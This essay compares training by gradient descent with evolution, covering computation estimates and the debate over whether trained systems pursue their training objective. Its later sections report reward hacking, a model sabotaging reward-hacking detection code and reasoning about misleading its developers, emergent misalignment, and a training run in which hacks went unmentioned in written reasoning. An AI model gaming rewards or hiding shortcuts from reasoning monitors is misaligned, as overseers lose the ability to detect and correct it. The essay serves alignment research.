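| 4 | 41% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion |

Hundreds of hard steps are therefore very unlikely. Shulman and Bostrom add that the model implies, with high confidence, at most one hard step in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

But the calculation limits the number of hard steps, not their difficulty. The steps' probabilities cancel when we consider only planets where intelligence evolved, so a single step with a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would fit Earth's timing. The physicist Brandon Carter used the timing to argue that intelligence is rare. If intelligence usually arose quickly, we would expect to find ourselves much earlier in Earth's history. It would be a coincidence if the typical time matched Earth's habitable period, so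 Carter concluded that the typical time is probably far longer.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that observer selection weakens the evolutionary argument but does not destroy it. Training runs do not have this problem, because researchers exist whether or not a run succeeds and can count the failures.

### Two searches in different environments

Gradient descent usually needs far fewer trials than natural selection, because backpropagation computes a direction of improvement that mutation can find only by chance. However, it searches within limits that developers set. In ordinary training, the architecture is fixed and the loss must provide useful gradients. Evolution both created and adjusted the brain's architecture, while the physical world and other evolving organisms kept supplying new problems. Gradient descent could therefore produce less capable systems than evolution did, despite searching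 more efficiently, if its training environment is less varied.

Shulman and Bostrom doubt that evolving intelligence on a computer would require a close copy of the world in which our ancestors evolved. Simulating such a world in full physical detail would take an impossible amount of computation. Natural selection often works against intelligence, because intelligence can require more energy and a longer childhood, and an animal that will probably die young has little time to use what it learns. An artificial environment that directly rewards abstract reasoning could be more efficient.

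Language models learn from text that people wrote. This text includes explanations, worked proofs and corrected mistakes, which can serve as the intermediate steps that make hard functions learnable. Evolution produced intelligence where none existed, without any such text. The success of language models therefore shows that gradient descent can build a capable system from a large record of human writing, which is different from what evolution did.

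This difference also means that the observer-selection objection does not apply to language models. Even if human intelligence had only a one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of evolving, it did evolve, and developers can train models on what humans have produced.

Some networks have learned without examples from humans. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. But a board game is a tiny, exactly specified environment, so this is only limited evidence that gradient descent could produce general intelligence from scratch.

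### Evolution's computation and the largest training runs

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation evolution used, as a guide to what training a transformative AI (TAI) might require. The estimate counts the operations that all animal brains have performed since the first neurons:

- The first nervous systems appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 10¹⁶ seconds.
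- At a typical moment, about 10²¹ animals were alive, most of them as simple as a nematode worm, whose nervous system performs perhaps 10⁴ operations per second. Together they performed about 10²⁵ operations per second.
- Multiplying the two figures gives 10⁴¹ operations.

All of these inputs are rough guesses. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* suggests an upper bound of 1.79 × 10⁴⁰ instead. Shulman and Bostrom had estimated that rerunning a billion years of evolution in one year would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending largely on how much detail a simulated neuron needs. Over a year, that comes to between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. Neither their estimate nor Cotra's includes the computation needed to simulate bodies and environments.

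Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the most of any model in the figures that the research organisation Epoch AI had published by July 2026. Companies often keep such numbers secret, so newer models may have used several times as many operations.

| Process | Operations | Multiple of Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| Training AlphaStar, a StarCraft program from 2019 | 10²³ | 1/5,000 |
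| One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁴ | 1/500 |
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 200 trillion |

If evolution performed 10²⁵ operations per second, Grok 4's training used as much computation as 50 seconds of evolution. Cotra made a similar comparison for AlphaStar, whose training was equivalent to less than one second of evolution. If networks needed as much computation as evolution did, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably like tiny jellyfish.

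Part of the gap exists because evolution is a wasteful way to search for intelligence. Much of natural selection acted on other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring. Populations grew as large as their food supply allowed, even if a search could have used fewer individuals, and survival is a noisy test of ability. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude of computation, but found no good basis for choosing between these figures.

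Backpropagation's directed steps account for another part, and human-written text accounts for a third part, because a language model does not have to rediscover what people have already written down. Evolution's total computation also went into producing the senses, movements and instincts of every animal species, most of which a language model does not need.

Nobody has measured how much each of these factors contributes, so the ratio of 200 trillion does not measure how much better gradient descent is than natural selection. Cotra used 10⁴¹ mainly as a high estimate. She gave only about a 10% chance that training a transformative model with 2020 methods would take more computation than the evolutionary comparison implied. Even as a ceiling, 10⁴¹ is of little practical use to developers. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold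 a year since 2020. At that rate, it would take another 20 years to reach 10⁴¹.

### Which part of AI development corresponds to evolution?

Training Grok 4 took 200 trillion times less computation than evolution, but 500 times more than a human life. Whether training looks efficient or wasteful therefore depends on which of the two it is compared with.

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the AI researcher Jacob Buckman compares training to evolution, and learning within a prompt to human learning. A model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, much as a person can from a short explanation, without any change to its weights. Training is far slower. Cotra calculates that a person would need about 100 lifetimes to read the 300 billion tokens on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. At the same rate, the 45 trillion tokens used for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would take about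 15,000 lifetimes. Training a model on one skill can also ruin another, while people rarely lose a skill suddenly. Buckman thinks critics who treat these differences as signs that deep learning is inadequate have compared training with the wrong process.

Buckman also points out that this comparison has a weakness, because large models have more parameters than human DNA has room for. The human genome contains about 750 megabytes of information. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, almost 190 times as much. The human brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, so the genome has less than one ten-thousandth of a bit for each. It can therefore encode only ways of growing and adjusting synapses, not their individual strengths, which leaves much of the detail to development and experience.

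This favours Scott Alexander's comparison, in which AI developers correspond to evolution and training corresponds to learning within a lifetime. The AI researcher Quintin Pope defended a version of it in 2023. The comparison is also close to Turing's proposal, in which the experimenter selects and the machine learns. But developers have foresight, so on this view the counterpart of evolution in AI is not a blind search.

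In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy called pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point from which other kinds of learning can work. He also warned against comparing language models too closely with animals, and described the models as ghosts instead. A zebra can run soon after birth because evolution prepared its brain, whereas a language model acquires its starting point by imitating what people have written.

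We do not have to choose between these views to claim that search can produce intelligence. Human intelligence came from selection over generations together with learning within lifetimes, and AI development also combines a slow outer process with faster inner ones. The choice matters when we compare individual parts of these processes. For instance, a child's ability to learn a word from a few examples is a fair standard for learning within a prompt, but not for pretraining if pretraining also has to produce what the child inherited through evolution.

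### Selecting networks for their ability to learn

Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, combined evolution and gradient descent in small networks. In each generation, the networks were trained briefly by gradient descent, and their scores afterwards determined which had offspring. The offspring inherited their parent's weights from before this training, with random noise added. A parent's learning could therefore affect how many offspring it had, but not the weights they inherited.

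One task was to learn the attributes of various plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. After 4,000 generations, newly created networks still performed no better than at the start, but they learned much faster. Gradient descent took an average of 1,597 passes through the data to train an ordinary network to the required level, and only 148 to train an evolved one.

Ordinary networks learned to tell plants from animals before they learned to tell birds from fish, but the most evolved networks showed no such sequence.

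Another task was to balance a pole on a moving platform for up to 1,000 time steps. When Midler and Pan Vazquez selected networks directly for their performance, the networks lasted all 1,000 steps. Networks selected for their performance after brief training lasted only about five steps without that training, no longer than other untrained networks. But their choices to move left or right matched those of successful networks more often than chance would explain, so selection had given them part of a strategy.

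The same kind of search can therefore produce either a finished skill or a readiness to learn, depending on when selection happens. Pretraining rewards good predictions directly, which resembles selection for a finished skill. But it also rewards some learning, because a model predicts the end of a long text better if it can learn from the beginning. This partly supports Buckman's comparison.

In the experiment, evolving the readiness to learn took 400,000 training passes in a single line of descent (4,000 rounds of 100), but saved each later network only about 1,450. The networks evolved and trained on the same task, so the result does not show that they would learn an unfamiliar one faster.

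### What the results of 2026 settle

*OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, 2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitable grid of points gives slightly more than n pairs when n is large, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. The model proved that some arrangements do, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

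This result shows that training by local search can produce a system that solves a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for 80 years. Being a product of hill climbing is therefore no longer a reason to think that a system cannot do original mathematics. This conclusion does not rely on the analogy with evolution, so it does not depend on how lucky human evolution was or which part of AI development it resembles.

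One disproof by OpenAI's models does not show that the same kind of training can produce every human ability. Human brains show that a physical system can have all of these abilities, however brains arose. Evolution adds evidence that a search without foresight, and without intelligent beings to imitate, found such a system at least once. The disproof cannot replace this evidence, because OpenAI's models learn from what people have written. Evolution therefore remains the main evidence about whether training could reach general intelligence without human writing to learn from. It is also the only basis for estimating how much computation that would take, and those estimates differ by many orders of magnitude.

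## Whether a system aims at what it was optimised for

Some writers on AI safety expect trained networks to depart from their training objective, by analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet many people today choose to have one child or none. To assess this argument, we need to distinguish between what a process selects for, what the resulting system represents as a goal, and what the system does in new conditions.

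What a system aims at can differ from what it was optimised for, even in a simple case. When an egg rolls out of a greylag goose's nest, the goose hooks its bill over the egg and rolls it back. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen reported in 1938 that when they removed the egg partway through, the goose often finished the movement with nothing under its bill. Selection favoured geese that recovered their eggs, but a goose can recover an egg without representing its recovery as a goal.

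### Executing adaptations

An adaptation is a trait that became common because it helped ancestors reproduce. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides, who described organisms as "adaptation-executers", meaning that they carry out the adaptations they inherited and do not try to maximise their fitness. Selection only changes which genes are common, according to how well their earlier carriers reproduced, so it cannot respond to one person's situation.

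People go on liking sugar and fat, which were hard for our ancestors to get, even when they eat too many calories and too few vitamins. If their taste buds adjusted to maximise fitness, they would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

| Selected for | What the animal has | What it does in new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping eggs in the nest | A movement that the sight of an egg sets off | Finishes the movement without the egg |
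| Getting enough energy | A taste for sweetness | Buys sweeteners that contain no energy |
| Reproducing | Sexual desire | Uses contraception |
| Raising children | Tenderness towards small, helpless creatures | Keeps puppies |

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, concluded that past selection explains an organism's present design and that present conditions do not explain it at all. The organism behaves adaptively today only where its surroundings resemble the ancestral ones in the ways that matter to its adaptations. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, argued that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about the past, so it commits a biologist to some view of past environments. The first column of the table is therefore its least certain part, since we can observe that people like sweetness but have to infer why the liking spread.

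### From human aims to AI aims

Evan Hubinger and colleagues set out the argument about AI carefully in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Gradient descent searches for weights that lower the training loss. The resulting network might also run a search, comparing possible plans by how well they serve an objective of its own. They called such a network a *mesa-optimiser* and its objective a *mesa-objective*. The mesa-objective could differ from the training loss, because the loss measures only how the network behaves.

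Hubinger and colleagues used evolution as an example. A plant carries out responses that selection has fixed in advance, while a human brain searches for ways to reach goals such as food and comfort. These goals are proxies because pursuing them usually led to reproduction in the ancestral environment. They also explained why optimisation might settle on proxies. An infant that dislikes pain learns at once to be careful after stubbing a toe, whereas one whose only goal was to spread its genes would first have to work out how the injury affects that goal.

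Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a stronger conclusion in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument has three premises:

1. Natural selection selected our ancestors for reproduction.
2. Humans ended up with other aims, and pursued them at the expense of reproduction once technology allowed it.
3. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respects that produced this outcome.

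They conclude that AI systems will acquire aims that their developers did not choose, and will act on them once they are capable enough.

*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) quotes an earlier essay by Yudkowsky that gives a reason to expect the problem to grow with capability. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to false predictions, but it cannot correct a wrong goal if the system behaves well in every training case. Skills should therefore carry over to new conditions better than good aims do. Soares gives the example of the Moon landing, which humans managed without generations of selection among rocket engineers. Their abilities extended far beyond the conditions in which they evolved, but their aims did not shift towards reproduction in the same way. In a passage reproduced in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), Soares says that our ancestors ate out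 of hunger because they could not reason about genetic fitness, and that their descendants still do even though they can reason about it.

### Human success as a species

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, disputes that the second premise describes a failure. Cannell argues that humans are a great success by the score evolution optimises, with a population more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. Some people also do want many descendants, so their genes would spread if other motives for having children failed. And if intelligence often led species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find ruins of earlier civilisations, built by intelligent dinosaurs, for example, but we have found none.

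The missing ruins are weak evidence, because humans are the only species known to have developed advanced technology. Cannell also acknowledges the problem of observer selection.

Several commenters objected to using human population size as the score. Selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the population grows. Suppose 100 animals carry a gene and 100 do not. If the carriers leave 90 offspring and the others leave 30, the gene's frequency rises from 50% to 75%, although there are now fewer copies of it. Such a gene can spread through the whole population while the species shrinks towards extinction. On this view, natural selection never favoured population size, and people who choose to have few children are failing by the relevant measure, the relative frequency of their genes.

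Cannell replied that the exact measure does not matter, because the disaster people fear from AI would correspond to a score of zero, and humans have not scored zero on any reasonable measure.

Both sides have a point, because they are assessing different claims. The second premise, which is about what people aim at, is well supported. A large population does not show that its members were aiming to enlarge it. Byrnes notes that if people explicitly wanted to maximise their genetic fitness, they would bid their life savings for the chance to become sperm donors. Most countries now have too few births to keep their populations stable. Cannell's argument weakens the inference that different aims lead to disaster, since for most of human history people pursued food, sex and status and multiplied anyway. It is uncertain how long that will last. Cannell says that contraception of some kind is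 at least 5,000 years old, but the contraceptive pill dates only from around 1960.

### Shaping a learner and shaping behaviour

The third premise is easier to dispute. Scott Alexander and others defend comparing training to learning within a lifetime. If that comparison is right, training shapes behaviour directly, whereas evolution did so mainly by building a learning process. That indirect route would explain why human aims differ from reproduction, and ordinary training may not have an equivalent.

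Quintin Pope developed this objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The genome could specify some innate rewards and a way of learning, but each person's particular aims form through experience. Someone who loves ice cream, for example, has eaten it, and their brain learned from the experience. A hunter-gatherer who never tasted it had a different upbringing and acquired different tastes. The usual account instead treats humans as one system that evolution trained on the savannah and that went wrong when it met ice cream. For Pope, the two people are like two networks that behave differently because they were trained on different data, so their different tastes are not evidence that one network will turn to new goals after its training is complete.

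In an answer to CuriousApe11's question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Steven Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of training but defends a smaller lesson, that a system trained with a reward R need not have the explicit goal of maximising R, or even know what R is. Evolution is a counterexample to the rule that every system aims at what it was selected for, but it does not show that gradient descent is likely to produce such a mismatch.

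Byrnes revises the comparison by replacing evolution with a fictional designer, Ev, who lived 100,000 years ago and wanted to make humans with high genetic fitness. Ev gives them a powerful ability to learn and innate drives such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sugar. She tests the design in Africa, adjusts it, and leaves. When she returns today, she finds people drinking Coca-Cola, exploring video-game worlds from a sofa, and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. In this story, Ev corresponds to AI developers and human learning to training, so Pope's objection to the original comparison no longer applies. Byrnes expects developers to face similar surprises if their systems can discover new ideas and technologies, because such systems will create conditions nobody tested.

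The story also leaves room for Cannell's reply, since Ev could be pleased that humans are so numerous rather than upset that they want other things. Byrnes thinks there is no answer to which she should be, because many different intentions would have led her to the same design. If people replaced their DNA with a more durable molecule, she might be delighted or horrified, depending on details of her goal that never mattered in the test environment. Developers' own intentions can also leave such cases undecided.

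Unlike Ev, who has to go away for 100,000 years, developers can examine a system's internal activity, test it in simulated settings and correct it as it works. Byrnes accepts that continuous supervision would change the situation, but doubts that people could keep up with a system that makes discoveries by itself.

Pope and the researcher Beren Millidge have a more direct reply to the claim that skills extend further than aims. People can often judge an outcome without knowing how to bring it about. Byrnes, summarising this view, gives the example of a super-plague, which a person can oppose without knowing how to make it. If training gives a system human preferences, those preferences already cover actions beyond its present abilities. The disagreement is then about whether training gives a system those preferences or only something that matches them in the training cases. We cannot learn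 which from evolution, because the answer depends on what the trained network has learned.

### Dogs, foxes and other products of breeding

Some critics consider selective breeding a closer comparison than natural selection. A breeder chooses which behaviour to favour and which conditions the animals live in, much as developers select training data and design rewards. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and looking at human faces can raise their oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding. Most breeds rarely attack people without provocation. *AI is a technology like wheat and horses* (Ruby, 2026) compares AI to wheat, horses and dogs, which people shaped to suit their needs without designing them part by part, unlike cars, where engineers understand why each part is there.

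Breeders can get a trait they know to select for, but selection also has side effects. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness alone, and some of their descendants had floppy ears and spotted coats. In 2019, Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out that the foxes came from fur farms that had already been breeding them for generations, and that some of these traits were older than the experiment. This weakens the foxes as evidence that selecting for one trait changes many others. A border collie is a clearer case of an animal carrying out the behaviour its breeders selected, since it may try to herd children when there are no sheep.

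Gradient descent has an advantage over breeding as a way to shape aims, both because it adjusts the weights directly and because it can strengthen concepts the model has already learned. A language model can learn from text a general concept of what people want from a companion, while a dog's genome contains no such concept. But a model can also describe what a villain wants, so having a concept does not mean that the model acts on it.

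The comparison with breeding supports the view that developers' choices influence what a system becomes, but it also has limits. Breeders have never had to manage an animal more intelligent than they are, and the comparison provides little evidence about a system that leaves its training conditions and can reshape its surroundings.

### Reward as a cause and reward as a target

In a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Alex Turner criticised the common assumption that reinforcement learning produces a system that wants reward. Turner argued that reward is better understood as a tool that shapes the system by strengthening whatever computations led to rewarded actions. Those computations need not refer to reward.

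A small example shows how this works. A cleaning robot can pick up litter for a reward of 1 or do nothing for a reward of 0, and it does each about half the time. It could also press a hidden button that sets its reward to 1,000, but the probability that it does so is one in a billion. In the standard method, the slope of average reward with respect to an action's score is

p × (r − r̄)

where p is the action's probability, r is its reward and r̄ is the average reward.

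| Action | Probability | Reward | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up litter | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Press the button | 0.000000001 | 1,000 | 0.000001 |

The button offers by far the highest reward, but its slope is 250,000 times smaller than the slope for picking up litter. That slope is also an average over all possible attempts. In a million actual attempts, there is a 99.9% chance that the robot never presses the button, in which case the button contributes nothing to any update. Training produces a robot that picks up litter. Whether it would press the button after learning about it depends on what else it has learned.

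People do not always seek reward either. Byrnes knows that cocaine would stimulate the brain's reward system but does not want to take it, and he argues that any theory of reinforcement learning that predicts that he would want to is wrong.

Turner's argument shows that training on a reward does not by itself make a system seek reward. It does not show that the system will seek what its developers intended, and it does not rule out networks that learn to pursue reward. If a model is trained on thousands of different tasks, guessing what the grader will reward may work on all of them.

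In 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for this in models at several stages of reinforcement learning. They trained each version further on invented documents describing the preferences of its grader and of another authority, such as its users or the law. They then measured which of the two the model tried to satisfy, and found signs of reward-seeking. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. A null result on one model does not overturn the original finding, but it suggests that this kind of training does not always produce reward-seeking.

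### A coin at the end of the level

Experiments on trained networks can test the evolution argument's conclusion without relying on evolution. Lauro Langosco and colleagues ran some of the best-known ones in 2022. They used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles and receives a reward for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right.

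When the researchers moved the coin, agents often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. Langosco and colleagues called this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than the training objective. In an ordinary breakdown, the agent would instead fall into pits or stand still.

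In a second game, agents received a reward for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, agents kept collecting keys they could not use. The human appetite for sugar is similar, since it was useful while sugar was hard to find.

CoinRun is a case of underspecification, since running to the right and seeking the coin earned the same reward in every training level. Moving the coin in as few as 2% of the training levels considerably reduced the failure. The problem is harder to fix in real tasks, because developers may not know which two goals earn the same reward in training.

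The behaviour also does not show that a CoinRun agent represents the end of the level as a goal. The agent could be executing a habit of running right, as the goose executes its egg-rolling movement. In 2023, Ulisse Mini, Turner and colleagues examined the internal activity of a network from another of Langosco's experiments. It had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found eleven channels that tracked the cheese's position, and by changing the activity in these channels they could often send the agent somewhere else. This is much better evidence that an agent represents a target, although this agent's tendency to head for the corner also affected where it went.

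These experiments show that gradient descent can produce a system that competently pursues something its developers did not choose. The researchers designed the training levels to allow this outcome, so the experiments do not show that it is usual.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In CoinRun, the unintended goal was closely related to the intended one, but language models can change in ways that are much harder to predict from the training task. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. The examples contained no opinions about people or AI. Yet when asked a set of open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as dangerous advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. The original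 GPT-4o did not give such answers. The researchers called this effect *emergent misalignment*.

In a control version of the training set, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but users asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on computer security. The model trained on this version did not become misaligned, so the flaws in the code could not have caused the misalignment on their own. The outcome depended on the context, which made the assistant's behaviour either deceptive or helpful.

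A likely explanation is that pretraining had already taught the model to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones. Strengthening a general tendency to act like a malicious character is one way to make insecure code more probable, but it also affects other answers. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI supported this explanation in a June 2025 study. They found a pattern of internal activity that was strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this pattern to a normal model made it misaligned, and suppressing it in a misaligned model reduced the misalignment. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples also restored normal behaviour.

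Emergent misalignment is further evidence that the behaviour a process selects for does not determine what the system will do elsewhere. But its mechanism has no obvious counterpart in natural selection, where there were no ready-made characters to select from. The finding therefore supports the conclusion of the evolution argument but weakens its third premise, because someone who reasoned only from evolution would have expected a different kind of failure. Emergent misalignment is also easy to reverse, which has no parallel in the human case.

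### The same exploit under two instructions

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning on programming tasks of the kind it uses to train its own models. A program could pass these tasks without solving the problem, for instance by stopping the test early and returning the code that signals success. Exploiting flaws like this is called reward hacking. Anthropic first trained a pretrained model on documents that described such tricks, then rewarded it for passing the tests.

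About when the model learned to cheat, it also began to do worse on tests of other behaviour. It reasoned about misleading its developers, and when the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. The researchers had not rewarded either behaviour. Ordinary safety training afterwards made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it had to act on its own.

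The researchers then changed the instructions during reinforcement learning. When they told the model that reward hacking was acceptable, or asked it to help find weaknesses in the tasks by hacking, it cheated more than 99% of the time. But its misalignment on the other tests fell by 75 to 90%, even though the reward and the rewarded action were the same. Anthropic's explanation was that the model had learned from pretraining to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that permission removed the association.

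*Puria's Shortform* (2026) describes a framework in which a model may act on any of several motivations, and rewarding an action strengthens whichever motivation produced it, at the expense of the others. Suppose a problem is too hard to solve honestly, and the model attempts it ten times. In nine attempts it tries to do what the user wants, and in one it tries to pass by any means.

| Instruction | Attempts to do what the user wants | Attempt to pass by any means | Average reward |
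|---|---|---|---|
| None about cheating | Work honestly, reward 0 | Cheats, reward 1 | 0.1 |
| Cheating is welcome | Cheat, reward 1 | Cheats, reward 1 | 1 |

As in the earlier reinforcement learning example, each attempt's multiplier is its reward minus the average. Without the instruction, the multiplier is 0.9 for the attempt to pass by any means and −0.1 for each of the others, so training favours the bad motivation. With the instruction, every multiplier is zero, so training does not change the balance between the two motivations. A real model's motivations are harder to separate, and Puria warns that nobody can yet reliably predict how a change in training will affect them.

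Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Price's equation serves a similar purpose for populations. The researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, argue that such measurements offer a common way to compare and test the qualitative arguments that now dominate the subject.

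Anthropic's result supports the evolution argument's claim that a developer who specifies only the reward has not specified the system's aims, since the same reward led to very different behaviour. But it also counts against part of the argument, because the developer could influence those aims with one line of text, which natural selection had no means of doing. The fact that gradient descent selects on behaviour therefore does not establish the strong conclusion that trained systems will have aims their makers did not choose. That conclusion would require evidence that developers cannot find and control the other influences on a system's aims. The experiment does not settle whether they can, because it involved only weaknesses that the researchers already knew about.

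### Penalising the words instead of the shortcut

Developers can also select for something other than what they intend. Modern language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this text for signs of reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

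| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80, so the penalty reduced the model's use of hacking vocabulary far more than it reduced hacking.

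Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

Reasoning that mentioned a shortcut earned a lower score, so training made such reasoning rarer. This does not show that the model had a goal of concealing its shortcuts, just as selection can make a conspicuous colour rarer in insects that have no intention of hiding. But the effect is the same as concealment for anyone who relies on the written reasoning to find out what a model is aiming at.
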